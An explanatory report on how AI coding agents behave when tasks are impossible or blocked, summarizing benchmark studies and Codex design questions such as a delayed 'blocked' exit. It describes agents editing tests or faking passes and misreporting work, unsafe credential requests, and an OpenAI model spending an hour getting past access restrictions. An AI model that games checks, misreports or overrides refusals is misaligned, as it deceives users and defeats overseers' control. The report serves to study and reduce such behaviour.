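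The same study suggests that permission to be honest may not be enough. In the main experiment, the researchers gave agents a tool for handing a problem to a person and told them to use it for lasting faults. Among runs in which the agent had seen enough evidence of the fault, the share that exhausted the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, even though agents could already end honestly without the tool. Agents received the tool and the instructions together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Qwen3-Coder-30B used the tool in only about a fifth of the runs with lasting faults, so such a tool doesn't help every model.

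### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) provides the best-known evidence on how agents behave when a task is impossible. The researchers took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong value, while in the "conflicting" version the tests require two different results for the same input. The researchers instructed agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed. An agent could pass only by violating the specification or changing the tests, so the researchers call the pass rate the cheating rate, which would ideally be zero.

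GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks built from SWE-bench, where an agent repairs a real codebase. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated on 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 on about 50% and o3 on 49%. Rates were much lower on short algorithm problems, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

The wording of the instructions affected how often GPT-5 cheated, especially on the algorithm problems. There it cheated on 92% of the conflicting problems under a loose prompt and 1% under the strict prompt that told it to stop. On the larger codebases, it cheated on 66% under the loose prompt and 54% under the strict one.

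In the main runs, an agent could say in prose that a test was wrong, but this did not end the run. The harness required a fixed number of turns and returned the failed tests after each unsuccessful submission. An agent under Codex's minimum is in a similar position during its first two turns.

Zhong and colleagues then gave the agent the option to stop. If it found an error in the task, it could flag the error and ask for human intervention, and the harness would end the run at once. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The option slightly reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks, but the researchers still recommend it.

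Averaged over all models, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the success rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. Whether repeated submissions are worthwhile depends on how common such impossible tasks are and how harmful cheating is. If one task in ten were impossible, 1,000 tasks would yield 27 more successes and 5 more cases of cheating, so repeated submissions would be worthwhile unless a case of cheating did more than about five times as much harm as a success did good. If three in ten were impossible, there would be 21 more successes and 15 more cases of cheating, and that threshold would fall to about 1.4 times.

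Pressure only partly explains the cheating. Agents cheated more often on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a shortcut requires some understanding of the codebase. An agent stuck on a hard problem may therefore be unable to fake a solution. An agent without a deployment key may also have no way to make the check pass, though it could still claim that the check had passed.

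Checking such work is hard because the tests pass. Zhong and colleagues had other models read the transcripts, which caught 42% to 65% of the cheating on the SWE-bench tasks. In several missed cases, the agent had justified its change as "backward compatibility". Hiding the tests from the agent nearly eliminated successful cheating but also lowered performance on ordinary tasks.

### Newer models

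The models in ImpossibleBench are now more than a year old. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, ran a similar test on current models. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. They told the agent that it had to implement the specification and that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. They counted it as cheating if the agent edited the test file or changed its solution to fit the faulty test.

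| Model | Cheated (of 120 runs) | Clearly explained the conflict, among runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | No such runs |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | No such runs |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 (65%) | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 (69%) | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 (69%) | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 (86%) | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 (100%) | 0% |

The two Claude models reported the contradiction in 238 of their 240 runs. Two judge models found that the agents that cheated had recognized the contradiction in their reasoning in 97% of cases. Kimi K3 cheated as often as Qwen3.7-Plus but usually told the user, so a developer could undo the change. Gemini reported only that all tests passed.

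"Cheating" may be too strong a word for some of these runs, because the instructions named two standards without saying which took priority. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is an acceptable outcome, cheating fell to zero in 280 runs. Without that sentence, the five models that cheated had done so in 88% of the matching runs. The added sentence both resolves the ambiguity and permits an unfinished result, so the experiment doesn't show which of these stopped the cheating.

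This result is evidence against the idea that agents make false reports mainly because they are not allowed to stop. These agents could submit an honest report from the start, and five of the seven models still usually cheated. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, also found cheating in tests where agents could always report the faulty test instead. GPT-5.6-luna, working alone, cheated in 7% of cases. When a sentence was added stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. A goal such as "make every check pass" implies something similar.

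Repeated failure may also make agents more likely to cheat. Ozer and Nti report that a prompt describing repeated failure and criticism raised cheating from 68% to 86% among GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen and DeepSeek. This analysis was exploratory, and the planned test, which combined the prompt with a threat of shutdown, was not significant after correction. Vaid found that 14% of agents cheated after seeing six teammates' honest attempts fail, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. When an agent must make a minimum number of attempts, the extra turns also fill its context with failed attempts, though neither study tested an agent's own failures over successive turns.

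These studies concern programming tasks with faulty tests. *CheatBench* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks, including mathematical research and professional office work, and also finds that current agents often cheat when a task becomes difficult. The newest Claude models' perfect record on faulty tests shows that cheating isn't inevitable, but that record may not carry over to other work. For example, Smyth and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 often claimed to have reviewed files it had never opened.

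### A delayed exit

ImpossibleBench shows that some models cheat less when they can end the run with an honest report. It does not show what happens when they can do so only from the third turn, because its comparison runs never offered that option. In Codex, the model can read from the start that "blocked" will become available. If agents wait for it, the delay may cause no false reports. If they act as though they had no such option until it becomes available, GPT-5's 45-point difference would be a better guide. That figure is probably closer to an upper limit on the effect of a delay than to an estimate of it.

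Part of that difference may also be mechanical. Using the exit ends the run, so the agent can't cheat later, whereas an agent that reports the problem in prose and gets another turn still can. This would apply to a delayed exit too.

An agent that is allowed to report being stuck at any time may do so too early. Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested one condition in which the environment failed for two calls and then recovered. In 10 of 816 runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent left its solution empty and asked a person for help, although the fault would have cleared. Requiring at least three calls before a request for help would probably have prevented most of these reports. The researchers counted one lasting outage as established only after three failures in a row, because the temporary fault looked the same for the first two. They warn that this is a rule for their experiment and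 not a general limit on useful retries.

To measure the effect of delaying when an agent may stop, researchers could give agents the same contradictory tasks and allow them to stop at any time, only from the third turn, or never. They would need to record false completion claims in each turn and whether the agent had already admitted the problem in prose. It would also help to include tasks with a missing credential, where no shortcut can produce a passing check.

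Until someone runs such a test, changing the wording of the goal looks like the easier remedy. Besides including the stop condition that OpenAI recommends, a user could state in the goal that leaving a check failing and explaining why is acceptable. A similar sentence worked for all seven models in Ozer and Nti's tasks, although none of them was required to make a minimum number of attempts.

### When the obstacle is a refusal

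Requiring a minimum number of attempts carries a different risk when the agent is blocked because someone has refused permission. Another attempt is usually worth making because it may succeed, but here success can be the harm. If a developer refuses a database migration and the agent carries it out through another script, the agent has overridden the developer.

A refusal also stands until the person or reviewer who made it changes it. The agent can't find out whether it now has permission by trying the same step again, even if the step goes through.

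A refusal may cover more than the exact command. To judge whether it covers an alternative, the agent can check whether the reason for the refusal still applies. If a developer refused a migration because it could destroy data, the refusal covers every other way of running that migration. If a reviewer refused a package download because the source was untrusted, the agent may still use a company-approved copy.

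"Permission denied" may mean that somebody chose to block access or that a file has the wrong settings. The agent can inspect the settings and report them, but if it still can't tell which it is, it should assume the denial was deliberate, because being wrong then leads only to one unnecessary question.

In runs where only outside help could remove the fault, Chen, Zhao and colleagues looked for unsafe requests, meaning attempts to obtain credentials or weaken the tests. When agents lacked the tool for asking a person, 3.8% of runs contained at least one unsafe request. The rate was 18% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for both Qwen3-Coder models. In every run with an unsafe request, the agent made at least one after it had seen enough to know it needed help.

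That timing is partly to be expected, because the evidence arrived after about seven or eight steps and agents then made 39 more calls on average. An agent also has no reason to look for a way around a barrier before it meets one. The comparison with the tool is more informative. Among runs with enough evidence, 3.89% included a later unsafe request without the tool, and 0.68% did with it. This is the best evidence that an early, legitimate way to stop makes agents safer as well as cheaper to run. Here too, the study compared a dedicated exit with none and did not test a delay.

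OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal evaluation in which OpenAI told a model built for long tasks to post its results only to an internal channel. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to publish results openly. Restrictions on outside access blocked it, and it spent about an hour finding a way past them. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

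A developer who measured only persistence would have ranked the earlier models lower, although stopping was the right response. OpenAI paused access to the model, developed new evaluations from such incidents, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. It then restored limited access. The company had found that its models retained instructions less well over long runs, so longer persistence can make an agent less likely to keep to the limits it started with. OpenAI trained this model to retain instructions better.

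The case isn't evidence against a three-turn minimum in particular, because OpenAI doesn't mention any minimum and an hour of work can fit into a single turn. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to the model's own persistence, which a minimum could reinforce but did not create here.

### Looking for a permitted alternative

An agent that stopped at every denial would often stop too soon. In Auto-review, a mode in which a separate agent approves or denies actions outside Codex's restricted environment, the working agent receives the reason for a denial and may continue. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex then found an acceptable solution in more than half of cases inside OpenAI. In the paper's illustration, the reviewer denies 7 of 10,000 actions. The agent continues by a safer route after four of these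 denials and stops to ask the user after the other three, so stopping every time would more than double the interruptions.

Trębacz and colleagues separate the reviewer from the agent doing the task because training an agent to finish tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle". The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far, so its approval of an alternative doesn't prove that the user would agree. To discourage attempts to get around the reviewer, OpenAI automatically stops a run after repeated denials.

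OpenAI's documentation also says that Codex treats an explicit denial differently from an ordinary error from the restricted environment. According to the *Auto-review* page, the agent needs the user to get past a denial. The user can approve one retry of the exact action that the reviewer denied, and the reviewer still checks that retry.

The published three-turn rule makes no such distinction. If the developer refuses the migration and no permitted route remains, the agent must still take two more turns, with instructions to keep advancing the goal. In those turns it might find a permitted alternative it had missed, but it might also try the forbidden one in another form. Codex could accept "blocked" immediately after a denial, provided the agent says which alternatives it considered. Codex could verify the denial itself, because the harness keeps its own record of recent denials.
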